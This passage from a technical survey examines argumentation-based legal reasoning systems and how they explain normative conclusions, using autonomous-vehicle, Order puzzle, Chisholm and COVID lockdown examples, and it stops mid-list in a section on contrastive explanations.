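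Modgil and Prakken, among others, question the condition. They point out that confirming an uncertain conclusion can strengthen it enough to defeat arguments it could not defeat before. Their objection is convincing if ranks measure certainty, but less convincing if ranks measure importance, since checking the staff register does not make a norm about professors more important. Pardo and colleagues also note that Dung's conditions seem to be motivated by last link, so last link does well on them, as one would expect.

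### When the dispute is about an earlier step

People sometimes disagree about a norm other than the last one. In Yu and Lu's example of the car accident, the argument for protecting the driver is first that a driver is a citizen and a living being, and second that the law must protect citizens' lives. The last principle is the safety of citizens' lives, which hardly anyone would dispute. But if an automated system drives the car, the disagreement is about whether the driver is a citizen and a living being, which the principle in the explanation does not address.

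Last link can still deal with this disagreement if someone states it as a norm. Yu and Lu add the norm that an AI driver is not alive, which attacks the first step of the argument. At that step, the norm that classifies the driver is the last one applied, so the system compares the principles behind the two classifications. If the classification of the driver as a living being fails, so does the duty to protect the driver.

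But the comparison needs a principle for each classification, and Yu and Lu specify neither. They suggest that further reasoning about facts and concepts could show that the norm about AI drivers should prevail. Until a designer supplies a ranking, the two classifications defeat each other. The explanation is also less informative than it could be, because it lists the classifying norm without its principle, even when the classification is the controversial part.

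A different problem arises when the evidence for an earlier step is poor but nobody can show that the step is wrong. Pardo and colleagues imagine that a zombie has slapped a man called Rob. The chance that he is infected may be as low as 10%. The relevant rules are:

- slapped by a zombie ⇒ infected (rank 1)
- infected ⇒ O(lock up) (rank 1)
- ⊤ ⇒ O(¬kill) (rank 2)
- infected ⇒ O(kill) (rank 3)

Under last link, Rob must be killed, since 3 is higher than 2. Under weakest link, people should lock him up but not kill him, a conclusion that Pardo and colleagues find more intuitive.

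The example mixes two kinds of rank. The 1 for infection stands for weak evidence, while the 3 for killing stands for the importance of a norm. Yu and Lu would avoid this by settling factual questions before the facts enter LeSAC. That only partly solves the problem, because LeSAC would then have to treat Rob as either infected or not infected for all purposes. The same evidence may be strong enough to justify locking him up but not nearly strong enough to justify killing him. Courts similarly require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages.

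Pardo and colleagues add that there is no choice to make between the methods in systems where only facts, not obligations, can trigger an obligation and no norms classify facts, because every argument then contains at most one norm. LeSAC, however, allows one obligation to trigger another. For example, the duty not to hurt a dog can trigger a duty to swerve. The earlier norm in such a chain imposes a duty, which may be unimportant, rather than classifying anything.

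### Three officers and a window

Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, study chains of this kind with an example known as the Order puzzle. Corporal O'Reilly receives orders from three officers, and it is winter:

- The Captain orders that the heat be on in winter (rank 1).
- The Major orders that the window stay closed in winter (rank 2).
- The Colonel orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on (rank 3).

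The argument for opening the window uses the Captain's order (rank 1) and then the Colonel's (rank 3). The argument for keeping it closed uses only the Major's order (rank 2). The last link principle therefore favors opening the window, while the weakest link principle favors keeping it closed.

Liao and colleagues compare these results with three established procedures for applying ranked norms. *Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition holds, if this creates no contradiction. *Reduction* starts with a candidate outcome and selects the norms whose conditions would hold under it. It then removes those conditions, runs Greedy, and keeps the candidate if Greedy produces the same outcome. *Optimization* goes through the norms from the highest rank to the lowest, keeps each one that doesn't contradict those already kept, and then draws the conclusions that follow.

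| Procedure | Resulting duties | Order set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heat on, window closed | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | heat on, window open | the Major's |
| Optimization | window closed | the Captain's |

Greedy sets aside the Colonel's order, which ranks highest, because that order applies only once the heat is on, and by then Greedy has already closed the window. Optimization sets aside only the Captain's order, which ranks lowest, because the corporal can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heat off. Neither last link nor weakest link produces this solution. That counts against relying on last link when the first norm in a chain is an avoidable duty. An explanation that cites only the Colonel's authority for opening the window would also hide that the Colonel's order applies only because of the Captain's.

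Liao and colleagues prove that the match between the procedures and the two methods is general, provided that every norm has a different rank. Their proofs use *stable extensions*, which are sets of arguments that do not defeat one another and that defeat every argument outside the set. Under this condition:

- Greedy gives the same conclusions as a version of weakest link that ignores the norms two arguments share.
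- Reduction gives the same conclusions as last link.
- Optimization gives the same conclusions as weakest link with additional defeats, which remove arguments that depend on norms the procedure has set aside.

The qualification about shared norms can change the outcome. Suppose the library has a rank 2 norm that people who misbehave keep their access, alongside its rank 3 norm that they lose it. Both arguments rely on the rank 1 norm that snoring is misbehaviour. Under ordinary weakest link with elitist comparison, both have a strength of 1, so they tie. If one ignores the shared norm, rank 3 defeats rank 2. Yu and Lu's option of replacing LastPrin with Prin uses ordinary weakest link, so the result about Greedy does not apply to it.

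Last link has its own weakness, as an example from Liao and colleagues shows. In a tax-law version of the example, a person who spends half the year in a country is a resident according to a norm of rank 1 and a non-resident according to a norm of rank 2. Residents are taxpayers (rank 3), and taxpayers are residents (rank 4). The direct argument for residence is defeated because its norm has the lower rank. But a longer argument goes from residence to taxpayer status and back to residence, and because its last norm has rank 4, it defeats the argument for non-residence. The longer argument adds no evidence, yet it produces a second stable extension in which the person is a resident. The argument for non-residence can still defeat the longer argument at its first step, so the system has two possible answers, whereas weakest link would have one.

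In another of their examples, the last-link principle produces no stable extension. LeSAC uses complete extensions instead. At least one always exists, although it may leave the disputed question open.

The proofs do not extend to rankings with ties. Suppose two norms of rank 1 lead from a to b and from a to c, and two norms of rank 2 lead from b to ¬c and from c to ¬b. Greedy accepts b or c but never both, because whichever it accepts first triggers a higher-ranked norm against the other. Weakest link also allows an outcome with both b and c. In LeSAC, several norms can share a principle and some principles may have no rank relative to each other, so ties and unranked pairs are likely. Liao and colleagues leave the choice among the three procedures to the needs of the application.

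## What does the finished list of norms and principles contain?

Once LeSAC has determined which arguments to accept, it can explain a conclusion using the records it kept while building those arguments. Yu and Lu define which records belong in the explanation (Definition 11) and work out the lists for two cases about autonomous vehicles. The lists are short and fairly readable, but they often leave out whatever decided the conflict.

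### From an accepted argument to a list

Suppose the system accepts a conclusion α. Definition 11 takes an argument A for α and an argument B that defends A, both from the same complete extension. The explanation is:

Exp(α) = 𝒞(A) ∪ 𝒞(B) ∪ {<ₗ}

- 𝒞(A) = Norms(A) ∪ LastPrin(A), which means all the norms in the supporting argument, plus its last principles;
- 𝒞(B) = Norms(B) ∪ LastPrin(B), which means the same for the defending argument;
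- <ₗ is the priority ordering, restricted to the last principles of A and B.

Yu and Lu intend the first part to show how the system reaches α and the second to show why α is justified. They intend the ranking to show the basis for the most relevant preferences.

A and B can be the same argument, since an argument may defeat its own attackers. If nothing defeats A, any accepted argument counts as defending it, even one about an unrelated matter. Yu and Lu clearly do not want unrelated norms in the list, and in such cases they use A itself, or A with a strict step added.

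Under the credit law from the earlier sections, the definition gives two possible lists for someone who has a licence and is insolvent, because the system accepts two arguments for the prohibition. The ban argument uses s5, which bans insolvent people, and s4, which forbids credit activity to anyone who is banned. The default argument uses only s1. Suppose each norm has its own principle, with q1 behind s1, q2 behind s2 and so on.

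| Supporting argument | Defending argument | Norms listed | Principles and ranking listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban argument | Ban argument | s5, s4 | q4 |
| Default argument | Ban argument | s1, s5, s4 | q1, q4, q1 < q4 |

Neither list includes the licence norm s2 or the ranking of q4 above q2 that defeated it. The second list contains a ranking, but it compares two norms that both forbid credit activity.

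The same thing happens in other cases, because A and B are both accepted and therefore do not conflict. A ranking that settles a conflict compares a winner with a loser, so Definition 11 can list it only if the loser's last principle is also a last principle of A or B.

### What the definition leaves out on purpose

The list contains no facts, but a careful reader can recover them. If a condition of a listed norm does not come from another listed norm or a strict rule, it must be a fact. From s5 and s4, for example, one can work out that the person is insolvent. Yu and Lu argue that the list shows every norm the argument applies, so the conditions of those norms must be among the accepted facts or follow strictly from them. This leaves out conditions that come from other norms, as "banned" comes from s5.

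The list also omits strict rules, such as the rule that derives a permission from an obligation, and the principles behind every norm except the last. Yu and Lu describe the list as the basic elements of an explanation, to which the system can add more, such as all the principles associated with A.

### A passenger and a dog

In the first case, Roger is the only passenger in an autonomous car and has a pet dog called Pongo. Yu and Lu assume that a future law gives a sole passenger the responsibilities of a human driver. They ask whether Roger has to stay sober, and whom the car should protect first in an accident. Written partly in words, their norms are:

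| Norm | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| n1: Roger is a citizen and alive ⇒ O(protect Roger) | p1: protect the safety of citizens' lives |
| n2: Pongo is property ⇒ O(protect Pongo) | p2: protect citizens' property |
| n3: Roger is alive ⇒ O(protect Roger) | p3: protect life |
| n4: Roger is the only passenger ⇒ O(Roger is a driver) | p4: give the only passenger the driver's responsibilities |
| n5: Roger is a driver ⇒ O(Roger is sober) | p5: drivers must be able to control the car and watch the road |
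| n6: Roger is a passenger ⇒ P(Roger is not sober) | p6: passengers do not bear the driver's responsibility |
| n7: Roger is a driver ⇒ Roger is a citizen and alive | none given |
| n8: Pongo is a dog ⇒ Pongo is alive | none given |
| n9: Pongo is a dog ⇒ Pongo is property | none given |
| n10: Pongo is alive ⇒ O(protect Pongo) | none given, presumably p3 |

The rankings are p2 < p3 < p1 and p6 < p5 < p4.

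One argument uses n4 and n5 to conclude that Roger must be sober, and another uses n6 to conclude that he need not be. The first defeats the second because p5 outranks p6.

The argument for protecting Roger uses n7 and n1. There are two arguments for protecting Pongo, one as property (n9 and n2) and one as a living being (n8 and n10). Yu and Lu take protecting Pongo to mean prioritizing the dog's safety, for example by steering to keep the dog from taking the direct impact. They assume that the car cannot guarantee that it will fulfill both duties. The argument for Roger defeats both arguments for Pongo because p1 has the highest rank.

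Yu and Lu print these explanations:

| Accepted conclusion | Printed list | Their reading, in short |
|---|---|---|
| O(Roger is sober) | n4, n5, p5 | The law gives the only passenger the driver's responsibility, and drivers have to be sober so that they can control the car and watch the road. |
| O(protect Roger) | n7, n1, p1 | The car has to protect Roger because the law protects the lives of citizens. |

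They add that cancelling the duty to protect Pongo, a dog, does not forbid anyone to save him. In their logic, "not obligatory to protect" means only that not protecting is permitted.

The sobriety list has a small error. It gives p5 as the principle that a driver must stay sober while driving, which only repeats n5. Yu and Lu's reading uses the original p5, about controlling the car and watching the road, which gives a reason for n5.

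### The missing permission

A passenger who asks why they have to stay sober probably believes that passengers may drink. That is correct as a general rule, and the system includes it as n6. The printed list does not mention n6, its principle p6 or the ranking p6 < p5. The reader learns that drivers must be sober and that Roger has a driver's responsibilities, but not that the permission for passengers was considered and outranked.

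Yu and Lu require an explanation to include reasons for rejecting the alternatives, particularly conflicting ones. The sobriety list applies Definition 11 correctly but does not meet this requirement, because the definition collects only supporters and defenders. Here the defender is the sobriety argument itself, extended by the strict step from "must be sober" to "may not be drunk", so it adds no norms or principles. There is also only one last principle, so there is nothing to rank. One remedy would be to list the losing argument next to the winning one.

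The list for protecting Roger has the same gap, as it omits the fact that there was a dog in the car.

However, a different choice of supporting argument would produce a better list. Roger also has an argument through n3, which protects him only as a living being. If n10 rests on p3, this argument ties with Pongo's argument as a living being, and the argument through n1 can defend it. Definition 11 then gives n7, n3, n1, p3, p1 and the ranking p3 < p1, which defeats Pongo's stronger argument. The list still does not mention Pongo, but it shows that protecting citizens comes before protecting life in general. The definition does not specify which supporting argument to prefer, so how much the reader learns can depend on which one the program picks.

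### Being a driver and having to be one

The sobriety list has a second fault, which is in its norms. Norm n4 concludes that Roger *ought to be* a driver, but n5 applies only if Roger *is* a driver. People do not always do what they ought to do, so LeSAC rightly has no rule for inferring α from O(α). It has a rule that extends an obligation to whatever strictly follows from the obligatory action, but that rule cannot link n4 to n5, because n5 is a norm, not a strict rule.

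If the accepted facts are only that Roger is a passenger and that there are no others, the program cannot apply n5. The only argument about sobriety then comes from n6, so the system permits Roger to be drunk. The program cannot build an argument for protecting Roger either, because n7 also requires Roger to be a driver.

The designer could enter "Roger is a driver" as a fact. Both arguments would then work without n4, so n4 should not appear in the sobriety list. The printed lists are inconsistent. The sobriety list includes n4, as if Roger's status came from that norm, while the protection list omits it, as if his status were a fact. Definition 11 requires each list to include all the norms in its supporting argument, so one of the lists must be wrong.

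The confusion may come from the wording in p4 that the only passenger "should be considered" to have the driver's responsibilities. This wording describes how the law classifies the passenger, not something the passenger has to do. The simplest correction is to remove the O, so that n4 becomes "Roger is the only passenger ⇒ Roger is a driver." The sobriety list is then correct, and n4 has to be added to the protection list.

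### A dog, a tree and a street lamp

In the second case, an autonomous vehicle with Roger on board meets Pongo in the road. Braking hard could endanger Roger. The car could swerve and hit a street lamp, which would damage the lamp, or it could hit a tree, which would damage the car but not endanger Roger. Yu and Lu number the norms afresh:

| Norm | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| n1: Roger is a citizen and alive ⇒ O(keep Roger safe) | p1 |
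| n2: O(keep Roger safe) ⇒ O(do not brake hard) | p1 |
| n3: Pongo is alive ⇒ O(do not hurt Pongo) | p2 |
| n4: O(do not hurt Pongo) ⇒ O(brake hard) | p2 |
| n5: O(do not hurt Pongo) and P(do not brake hard) ⇒ O(swerve) | p2 |
| n6: O(swerve) ⇒ O(hit the tree and spare the lamp) | p2 |
| n7: O(swerve) ⇒ O(hit the lamp and spare the car) | p2 |
| n8: Pongo is a dog ⇒ Pongo is alive | p3 |
| n9: Roger is a passenger ⇒ Roger is a citizen and alive | p4 |

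The principles are:

- p1: while driving, the safety of citizens' lives comes first (legal);
- p2: when it is safe, an animal's life counts for more than property (ethical);
- p3: nobody may deliberately harm living animals (legal);
- p4: passengers have the same protection as other citizens (legal).

Their ranking is p2 < p3 < p1, with p3 and p4 level.

The first conflict is about braking. The fact that Roger is a passenger leads, through n9, n1 and n2, to the duty not to brake hard. The fact that Pongo is a dog leads, through n8, n3 and n4, to the duty to brake hard. The argument against braking hard wins because its last principle is p1, while the other argument's last principle is p2.

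The car still has a duty not to hurt Pongo. By a strict rule, the duty not to brake hard implies a permission not to brake hard. Together with the duty to Pongo, this permission triggers n5, so the car must swerve. Norm n6 then directs it into the tree, and n7 directs it into the lamp. The car cannot do both, and the ranking leaves the two norms tied because they share principle p2. Yu and Lu assume that the manufacturer would rather not damage public property, because this could cause further problems, whereas a warranty or insurance can cover damage to the car. They enter this preference as a fact, which breaks the tie, so the car should hit the tree.

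The printed list for not braking hard contains n9, n1, n2 and p1. Yu and Lu take it to mean that the car cannot brake hard because this would harm the passengers, and the law prohibits harming citizens' lives. The list omits n4, the duty to brake for the dog, just as the sobriety list omitted the permission to drink. Here, though, the phrase "comes first" in p1 suggests that something else was given lower priority.

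The list for hitting the tree contains everything in the braking list, plus n8, n3, n5, n6, p2 and the ranking p2 < p1. In Yu and Lu's reading, the car hits the tree instead of braking hard or hitting an animal or a lamp, because citizens' safety takes priority over protecting animals and the manufacturer prefers the tree to the lamp.

This list includes the ranking that ruled out braking, because p2 supports both the losing duty to brake and the winning duty to hit the tree. That means p2 is already in the list when the definition adds the rankings.

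Some assignments of principles are odd. The legal ban on harming animals, p3, supports n8, which only classifies a dog as a living being. The duty not to hurt Pongo, which p3 would fit much better, is supported by the ethical principle p2. As a result, p3 is never a last principle and does not appear in either list. A regulator would find an ethical reason for avoiding the dog, although the system contains a higher-ranked legal reason.

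The tree list also shows a drawback of leaving out strict rules. Norm n2 concludes with an obligation not to brake hard, but n5 requires a permission not to brake hard. The strict rule that connects the two is not in the list. The sobriety list has a similar-looking gap between "ought to be a driver" and "is a driver", but no rule connects those. A reader would need to know the strict rules to tell that the first gap is harmless and the second is an error.

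### The manufacturer's missing preference

The tree list does not contain the preference for hitting the tree, although Yu and Lu's reading of the list includes it. The preference is an accepted fact that takes effect through strict rules, and Definition 11 leaves out both accepted facts and strict rules. The principles do not supply the preference either, because p2 ranks animals above property but does not compare trees with lamps.

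One can check this by removing the preference. The tree and the lamp would then belong to different extensions, and nothing in the system would favor either one. The list for the lamp would differ from the list for the tree only in containing n7 instead of n6. The list for the tree would be exactly the same as it was with the preference, so it cannot explain why the car hits the tree rather than the lamp.

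Yu and Lu add that the designer need not describe the reasons for the preference in more detail, since the law and public values leave the manufacturer some discretion. That may justify leaving out *why* the manufacturer prefers the tree, but it doesn't justify leaving out the preference itself, because the reader would then mistake a commercial choice for a requirement of law or ethics. If the lamp's owner or the car's buyer complained, the preference would be the part of the decision they cared about.

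The printed list also does not quite follow from the definition. The lamp argument threatens the tree argument and ties with it. The argument against hard braking cannot defend the tree argument from this threat, because not braking is compatible with hitting a lamp. The tree argument can defend itself, and if it is used as both A and B, Definition 11 gives all seven norms in the printed list. However, it gives only p2 as a last principle, without p1 or the ranking.

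Yu and Lu include p1 because they treat the argument against braking as a defender. This fits their wording of defeat, which compares an attacker with the whole argument it attacks. The braking argument and the tree argument both end in norms under p2, so on that wording the braking argument defeats the tree argument, and the tree argument needs a defender. But then the tree argument has two defeaters, and none of the arguments above defeats both. The definition would work better if B stood for all the defenders an argument needs, which seems to be how Yu and Lu apply it.

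### An axiom that points the wrong way

The preference between the tree and the lamp belongs to the logic from which LeSAC takes its strict rules. This is classical first-order logic with the operators O, P and *Pref*, where Pref(α, β) means that the designer prefers action α to action β. Yu and Lu add six axioms and two rules of inference, with ⊥ for a contradiction:

- A1: O(α) → P(α)
- A2: O(α) ↔ ¬P(¬α)
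- A3: O(α) ∧ O(¬α) → ⊥
- A4: O(α) ∧ O(β) ∧ Pref(α, β) → O(α) ∧ ¬O(β)
- A5: Pref(α, β) ∧ Pref(β, γ) → Pref(α, γ)
- A6: Pref(φ, ψ) → (O(φ) → O(ψ))
- R1: from O(α) and α → β, infer O(β)
- R2: from O(α) and Pref(α, β), infer ¬O(β)

A4, which Yu and Lu call "obligation cancellation", is one of the strict rules that break ties between duties. The axiom does not mention conflict, but a separate definition allows a preference between two duties only if they cannot both hold, the argument for the preferred duty is not the weaker one, and the facts do not already contain the opposite preference.

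As printed, A6 contradicts R2 whenever the preferred action is obligatory. Suppose the car has a duty to protect Roger, and the designer prefers protecting Roger to protecting Pongo. A6 then implies that the car also has a duty to protect Pongo, while R2 implies that it has no such duty.

In classical logic, an assumption that leads to a contradiction is false, so the designer's preference for Roger would by itself imply that the car has no duty to protect him. This argument uses no norms, so it would prevail and cancel the duty, and the car would save the dog.

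The two duties in A6 are simply in the wrong order. Yu and Lu explain the axiom as meaning that the preferred duty takes precedence if the other action is obligatory, and the strict rule r5 in the first case has this form:

Pref(protect Roger, protect Pongo) → (O(protect Pongo) → O(protect Roger))

In the tree case, the corresponding rule leaves out the condition, so the manufacturer's preference alone would create a duty to hit the tree. The outcomes Yu and Lu report do not depend on the printed A6, but a programmer who copied the axioms from the paper would get very different results.

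Even the corrected A6 is stronger than it looks, because together with R2 it lets the preference alone rule out a duty to protect Pongo, whether or not the car still has a duty to protect Roger. Suppose the car had a duty to protect Pongo. By the corrected A6 it would also have a duty to protect Roger, and by R2 it would then have no duty to protect Pongo, which contradicts the supposition.

This is a problem in the variation where an automated driving system replaces Roger. With the system classified as property, Yu and Lu conclude that the car should protect Pongo, because life ranks above property. But if the old preference is still among the facts, it cancels the duty to Pongo. The designer would have to remember to withdraw it, and the printed explanations would not show that it was there.

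### Later versions

By July 2025, Yu and Lu had posted only the original September 2024 version of the paper. Lu's publication list on the University of Edinburgh's *Yiwei Lu* page has no revised version either, although it stops at 2024. Their later articles change the system in several ways but do not correct the lists.

The closest successor is a Chinese-language article with the English title "An Argumentation System for Legal Reasoning Combined with Deontic Logic". In it, Yu, Lu and Schafer (2025), in *结合道义逻辑的人工智能论辩系统法律推理*, return to the sole passenger, now called John, and divide the explanation in two. One part shows how the system reached the conclusion, and the other shows why the conclusion is justified. Each part lists the facts and norms of an argument, but not its principles, although the article allows for displaying the ranking when needed. For John's duty to stay sober, the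 two parts contain:

- how the system reached it: the fact that John is a driver, and the norm that drivers must be sober;
- why it is justified: the fact that John is the only passenger, and the norm that the only passenger ought to be a driver.

Including the facts is an improvement because it shows the reader that the system takes "John is a driver" as given. The second part still concludes only that John *ought to be* a driver, so there is still a mismatch. Neither part includes the norm that lets passengers drink. The article has no preference operator, which removes the problem with A6 but also removes the method of choosing between the tree and the lamp.

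The new definition also requires a single defending argument to defeat every argument that defeats the supporting one. If the supporting argument had two defeaters that needed different replies, the explanation would therefore have no second part. The definition does not require the system to accept the defending argument either, so a rejected argument could appear as the justification.

Yu and colleagues drop the obligation and preference operators in their cross-border system and do not define an explanation. They criticise priority orderings as hard to see and trace, and attach numbers to the formulas instead. For a UK car adapted to the US market, the British ban on turning at a red light has the label 4, for mandatory rules, and the American permission to turn has the label 1. The permission's attack on the ban fails because 1 is less than 4. Readers can see why one conclusion prevailed,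 but only if the system also displays the losing one.

*A Quantitative Legal Support System for Transnational Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives every argument two scores, one for acceptability and one for rejectability. For example, British and Japanese rules allow speed radar detectors in cars, while French law prohibits them. Under one of the three scoring methods, the argument for installing a detector scores 0.17 for acceptability and 0.47 for rejectability, and the French prohibition scores 0.90 and 0.14. Designers can therefore still see the losing design and trace how the rules produced its scores. The article mentions that LeSAC ranks norms by their principles, but leaves that method aside and does not revise Definition 11.

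## How can the explanation show why rival conclusions were rejected?

Yu and Lu's list for Roger's duty to stay sober leaves out the norm that lets passengers drink, so a passenger cannot learn from it why that norm was overridden. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reasons for reaching one conclusion rather than another. Researchers have defined contrastive explanations of norms in at least three ways: as a dialogue in which the user argues for the rival conclusion, as the smallest change to the case that would overturn the result, and as a pair of facts that accounts for the difference.

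### Billie and her neighbours

The dialogue comes from van Berkel and Straßer (2024), in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*. They illustrate it with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, which has become a standard test for logics of obligation. In their version, a woman called Billie is subject to three norms:

- m1: ⊤ ⇒ O(help), so Billie must go and help her neighbours;
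- m2: help ⇒ O(tell), so if she goes, she must tell them that she is coming;
- m3: ¬help ⇒ O(¬tell), so if she does not go, she must not tell them that she is coming.

Billie does not go. Norm m3 is a *contrary-to-duty* norm, which applies only because she has violated another norm. She clearly should not tell the neighbours that she is coming. But in van Berkel and Straßer's system a duty can trigger a further norm, so m1 and m2 together produce a duty to tell them.

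To work out what Billie should do now, van Berkel and Straßer add a *constraint*, which requires her duties to be compatible with the fact that she is not helping. This removes m1. The dialogue uses five arguments:

| Argument | Reasons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| a | Billie is not helping; m3 | she must not tell |
| b | the constraint | m1 does not apply |
| d | m1, m2 | she must tell |
| e | Billie is not helping; m1, m2 | m3 does not apply |
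| x | Billie is not helping; m1, m2, m3 | contradiction |

Arguments b and e are undercutting attacks, the kind that LeSAC excludes. In this system, all attacks are of that kind.

### A dialogue with four requirements

Van Berkel and Straßer call the explainer a robot and the person who wants the explanation a human. The robot states an obligation, and the human asks why it holds despite an apparent duty to the contrary. The explanation succeeds if the dialogue contains:

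- an argument for the obligation, with an answer to every objection;
- an argument for the rival duty, and a proof that the two arguments cannot both stand;
- a refutation of the rival argument, again with an answer to every objection;
- no conflict between the robot's defence of its own claim and its refutation of the rival.

The robot has to provide the defence and the refutation. The human has to argue for the rival duty, prove the conflict, and point out any inconsistency in what the robot has said.

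In the successful dialogue, the robot says that Billie must not tell the neighbours she is coming. Billie asks why this holds despite her duty to tell them. The robot gives argument a, then asks what supports the duty to tell.

Billie objects to a with e, in which the duty to help and the norm for people who help lead to the opposite result, so m3 cannot apply. The robot replies with b, which removes the duty to help that e depends on. Billie cannot attack b because it uses no norms, so the robot has defended its claim.

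Billie then answers the robot's question by offering d as the argument for telling the neighbours and x as the proof that d conflicts with a. The robot uses b again, this time against d, which also depends on the duty to help. Billie has no reply to this either. The robot has used only a and b, which are compatible, so the dialogue meets all four requirements.

The dialogue fails if the robot starts by saying that Billie must tell the neighbours. The robot supports this claim with d, Billie replies with b, and the robot has no answer. Billie also supports the rival duty with a and proves the conflict with x. The robot attacks a with e, but Billie defeats e with b. The robot therefore fails to defend its claim or refute hers.

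A dialogue is *semi-successful* when the robot defends its claim but the human cannot show a conflict. For example, the restaurant owner might ask why he had to admit the service dog despite his duty to keep the kitchen clean, although he can do both. Van Berkel and Straßer think a good explainer should show that the duties are compatible and let the person withdraw or replace the question, but their dialogue does not yet allow this.

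They prove that these exchanges match the usual tests for accepting arguments if both sides use every argument available to them. In a sceptical version of the rules, the robot can defend exactly the arguments in the grounded extension. In a credulous version, it can defend any argument in at least one *preferred extension*, which is a set of arguments that defends itself and cannot grow without creating a conflict.

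The proof for the sceptical version also shows that if an argument is in the grounded extension, the robot can answer every objection to it using only facts and constraints. For instance, the robot could respond to e by starting a longer exchange about which of the three norms to give up, but it can instead answer e immediately with b.

The shortcut is efficient but can mislead. Billie has violated her duty to help, and the constraint sets that duty aside only for deciding what she should do next. But she hears that the duty does not apply because she is not helping, which sounds as if she has done nothing wrong. The first of van Berkel and Straßer's five open challenges is to avoid this problem by having explanations distinguish contrary-to-duty norms from genuine exceptions, such as a rule that lets medical staff park where others may not.

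### When both sides can win

Another of their challenges is to add priority orderings and permissions. An ordering matters in the restaurant case because the program could have the fact that the dog is a service animal, the federal norm and the health code, but no ranking between the two norms.

Under the credulous rules, the robot can successfully explain why the owner must admit the dog. The owner objects that the health code rules out the federal norm, the robot replies that the federal norm rules out the health code, and the owner may not repeat the objection. But a robot that took the opposite view could explain just as successfully why the owner must turn the dog away. Under the sceptical rules, the owner may repeat the objection and the robot may not repeat its reply, so neither explanation succeeds. The robot has no means of giving the correct answer, which is that the federal norm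 takes priority.

The remaining challenges are to tailor explanations to the listener and to cover reasoning from earlier cases, which is common in law and bioethics. To tailor an explanation, the explainer would need to ask questions, find the gap in the person's understanding and keep track of what each side has conceded. At present, the robot and the human draw on the same facts and norms. The human also has to produce x, a formal proof of inconsistency, which few passengers or restaurant owners could do.

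A program could produce such arguments for the user. *Proof-Search for Normative and Doxastic Reasoning and Its Use in Logical Argumentation* (Van Berkel and Sabatini, 2026) provides procedures for finding them. To check whether m1 and m2 support a duty to tell, the procedure splits m2 into two questions: whether its condition follows from the remaining material, and whether its conclusion produces the duty. It then splits m1 in the same way, until only questions of ordinary propositional logic are left. The same search finds counter-arguments, because a norm is inapplicable exactly when adding it would lead to a duty that violates the constraints. With these procedures, the user might only have to name the rival conclusion.

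### The smallest change that would overturn the result

Rotolo and Sartor do not need anyone to argue for the rival. They ask what would have to be different for the conclusion to fail. Suppose a system has norms R, facts F and a ranking >, and accepts the conclusion φ. A *fact-based contrastive explanation* of φ is a pair ⟨F⁻, F⁺⟩, where F⁻ contains facts to remove and F⁺ contains facts to add, such that:

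- the new set of facts, (F \ F⁻) ∪ F⁺, is consistent;
- the system no longer accepts φ;
- no smaller selection of the same changes would be enough.

A broader definition also allows changes to the norms and the ranking.

Their main example is adapted from temporary Italian measures against COVID. The facts are that people are infected, vaccinated, unmasked and old. Leaving out one rule that plays no role here, the norms are:

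- r1: infected and quarantined ⇒ no spread
- r2: infected ⇒ spread
- r3: infected and masked ⇒ no spread
- r4: spread and vaccinated ⇒ lethality not high
- r5: spread and old ⇒ high lethality
- r6: high lethality ⇒ hospitals collapse
- r8: hospitals collapse ⇒ lockdown obligatory
- r1 > r2, r3 > r2 and r5 > r4

The system uses r2, r5, r6 and r8 to conclude that a lockdown is obligatory. Vaccination supports a rival argument, which the system rejects because r5 outranks r4.

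Many changes would overturn this conclusion, such as removing the infection or the old age, or replacing "unmasked" with "masked". Adding a quarantine would also work, although Rotolo and Sartor do not list it. Removing any one of the norms r2, r5, r6 and r8 would also be enough.

For the ranking, Rotolo and Sartor delete all three preferences, which is more than their own definition allows. Deleting r5 > r4 is enough, because the arguments about lethality then tie and the system no longer accepts that the hospitals will collapse. The other two preferences concern norms that do not apply to these facts. Applied strictly, the definition therefore identifies the one preference that defeated the rival. Yu and Lu's sobriety list includes no such preference.

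The definition requires only that the original conclusion fail, not that the rival be established. Rotolo and Sartor add a norm that lets people live normally if the virus does not spread. Suppose someone asks why there is a lockdown rather than normal life. If nobody were old, there would be no lockdown, but the virus would still spread, so normal life would not be established. Removing the infection would also end the lockdown without establishing normal life, because r1 and r3 yield "no spread" only for infected people. Masks or a quarantine would both end the lockdown and establish normal life.

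Rotolo and Sartor have a separate definition for changes that would make a rejected conclusion acceptable. In this case, the change is that people are neither masked nor quarantined. A full answer to "why this rather than that?" has to satisfy both definitions.

Minimal changes can also reveal support that the winning argument does not mention. The Italian penal code punishes anyone who causes the death of "a man" (*uomo*), and courts almost unanimously apply this to victims of either sex. A court may justify this reading by citing only the constitutional principle of equality, although coherence with other statutes also supports it. An outside observer who looks for a change in the rules may explain the decision by removing the rules behind both arguments. Rotolo and Sartor connect such reasoning to Wambaugh's 1894 test, which identifies the binding reason in a precedent by denying an element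 of the case and asking whether the court could still have reached its conclusion.

How useful a minimal change is to the person affected depends on which one the system selects. People can put on masks, but they cannot become younger, and only a legislator can repeal r8. The definition treats all these changes alike. Rotolo and Sartor also acknowledge that finding minimal changes to norms and rankings is rather complex.

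### A pair of facts

*Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* (Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, 2025) builds on logics by Lennart Åqvist that rank imaginable situations from better to worse. In these logics, ○(B/A) means that B is obligatory given A, and is true if B holds in all the best of the situations where A holds. P(B/A) means that B is permitted given A, and is true if A does not make the opposite of B obligatory. At its simplest, a *deontic explanation* of an obligation or permission is a set of norms and facts from which it follows, with nothing superfluous.

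To decide which norm prevails, Ciabattoni and colleagues use specificity instead of a ranking. They call an action *deliberatively obligatory* if:

- the facts do not already settle whether the person does it;
- the norms and facts make it obligatory;
- no more specific fact about the case triggers a permission to do the opposite.

For example, Austrian law forbids vehicles longer than 12 metres to drive, but allows those that exceed the limit by at most 500 millimetres because of aerodynamic devices:

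- ○(¬drive / over 12 m)
- P(drive / over 12 m, by at most 500 mm, because of aerodynamic devices)

A long lorry with such a device satisfies both conditions. The permission prevails because its condition is more specific.

A contrastive explanation then names two conditions, C and D. The fact that C holds, rather than D, explains why someone must do A rather than being permitted to do B if three requirements hold:

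- C is true and triggers the duty to do A;
- doing both A and B is impossible;
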